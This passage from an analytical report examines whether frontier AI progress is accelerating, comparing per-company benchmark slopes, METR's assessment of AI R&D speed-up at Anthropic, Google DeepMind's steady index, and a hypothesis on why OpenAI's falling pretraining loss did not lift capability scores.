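The overall record doesn't show what individual companies did. In late 2026, LessWrong user nostalgebraist looked at each company's best models separately (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's stayed the same that year and roughly doubled in late 2025.

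The record score rises at the pace of whichever company is in the lead. Suppose one company's pace doubles from 8 to 16 points a year, and a rival's later doubles from 10 to 20. When the rival takes the lead, the record's pace rises from 16 to 20 points a year, an increase of 25%. Someone who heard about both doublings might wrongly conclude that progress had become four times as fast.

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. The table divides each gain by the time between the two models' releases.

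| Company | Models compared | Period | Gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 – August 2024 | 2.9 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro | September 2024 – December 2025 | 18.4 | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2024 – September 2025 | 20.4 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 – June 2026 | 15.6 | 22 |
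| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | May 2024 – November 2025 | 25.9 | 17 |

The two companies clearly changed pace at different times, but the size of each change is uncertain. OpenAI's early pace was 2 points a year if measured from GPT-4, but almost 10 if measured from InstructGPT, a much weaker model released in January 2022. The intervals around Anthropic's last two scores are wide enough to allow a pace anywhere from about 17 to 28 points a year.

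Combining data from several companies can even produce a speed-up when no company has changed pace. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from the revenue of leading AI companies. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualised 8-fold in early 2026 as Anthropic's share of the total grew. If one company grows 3.5-fold and the other tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold when the faster company has a tenth of the revenue and 6.8-fold when it has half.

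### Anthropic since October 2025

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the summer and autumn of 2026 investigating the company's speed-up. They held about fifteen interviews and examined unpublished data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

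The main published evidence for a speed-up comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the speed-up may be smaller than the interval suggests.

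The ratio depends on which models are counted. It fell to 1.4 when other developers' models were included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been understated, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The website Globaia reports that METR's ratio is higher than Anthropic's own mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

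A ratio near two matters because Anthropic had used that figure in its own reporting. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that in August the company publicly described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from a private version of the report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, which is too uncertain to distinguish reliably from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

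METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed, with some putting AI's effect as high as twelvefold in informal polls. METR gave these answers little weight and noted that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

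nostalgebraist proposes a simpler cause. OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 came with large-scale RL for reasoning, at a time when coding agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's similar speed-up could be the same change arriving later. One difficulty is that Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break. It may not have scaled up RL fully until later that year.

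If Anthropic adopted a better training method once, its new slope should stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If better models are speeding up research on their successors, the slope should instead keep rising.

People also disagree about whether the AECI data show a single change of slope. In dprkay's reading, scores jumped with the larger Mythos models and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. Delaying the change of slope by ten weeks, to give researchers time to start using the new model, raises this figure to 1.69. dprkay thinks the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace.

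A jump combined with a smaller change of slope is hard to rule out. METR's recent line rises about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. If the pace had increased only by dprkay's smaller ratio, it would now be about 25. If Anthropic tested eight models a year, with a scatter of 1.5 points, it would take more than a year to tell a pace of 29 from a pace of 25.

dprkay also suspects that indices like these tend to produce straight lines, because benchmark designers respond to the latest models and developers respond to the latest benchmarks. If so, the index could hide a gradual acceleration and show it as a few straight stretches.

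By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google DeepMind attributed an above-trend score for Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment. Epoch AI's scores to August also show no speed-up at Google. They rose only 4 points from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Gemini 3.7 Flash, though most of Google's releases after February were smaller Flash models. Google's and Anthropic's reports can both be right, since they rely on different indices and models.

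### Why loss bent and the indices did not

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026, but its ECI scores show no comparable speed-up. The company's best score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 161.7 in April 2026, then did not improve before mid-August. The rate of increase is 18 points a year when measured through April and 10 when measured through August, compared with 15 before.

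The size of the mismatch can be roughly estimated from the step between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when loss fell by 0.08 and the index rose by about 7 points, or about 0.9 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. At that rate, the fall in loss would have added about 2 points a year before February 2026 and 14 points a year afterwards. If all other sources of progress had continued unchanged, OpenAI's pace should have risen from 15 to about 27 points a year.

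Techkoll summarises an explanation that METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed on December 5, 2026. Models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens, for example by reasoning longer. A company can increase this gain without changing a model's pretraining loss. The ECI and METR's capability index both let models use output tokens flexibly, so such improvements raise scores on both.

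On this account, OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 models improved mainly by making better use of extra tokens, while its 2026 models relied more on better pretraining. The index rose at a similar pace throughout because gains from pretraining grew as gains from extra tokens shrank. In the rough calculation above, the contribution from everything except loss would have had to fall from about 13 points a year to 4 or fewer.

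GPT-5.5 scored 21 points higher on the index than GPT-4.5, although their losses were about the same. Longer reasoning probably explains part of this difference, but other kinds of RL might too, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. The explanation also requires the two sources of progress to have changed at nearly the same time and by nearly the same amount, which would be quite a coincidence.

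METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a note that has had less review than its usual reports. Evaluators could test it by giving every model the same limited number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's scores under that limit should rise slowly in 2024 and 2025, then bend upward in early 2026 along with the improvement in loss.
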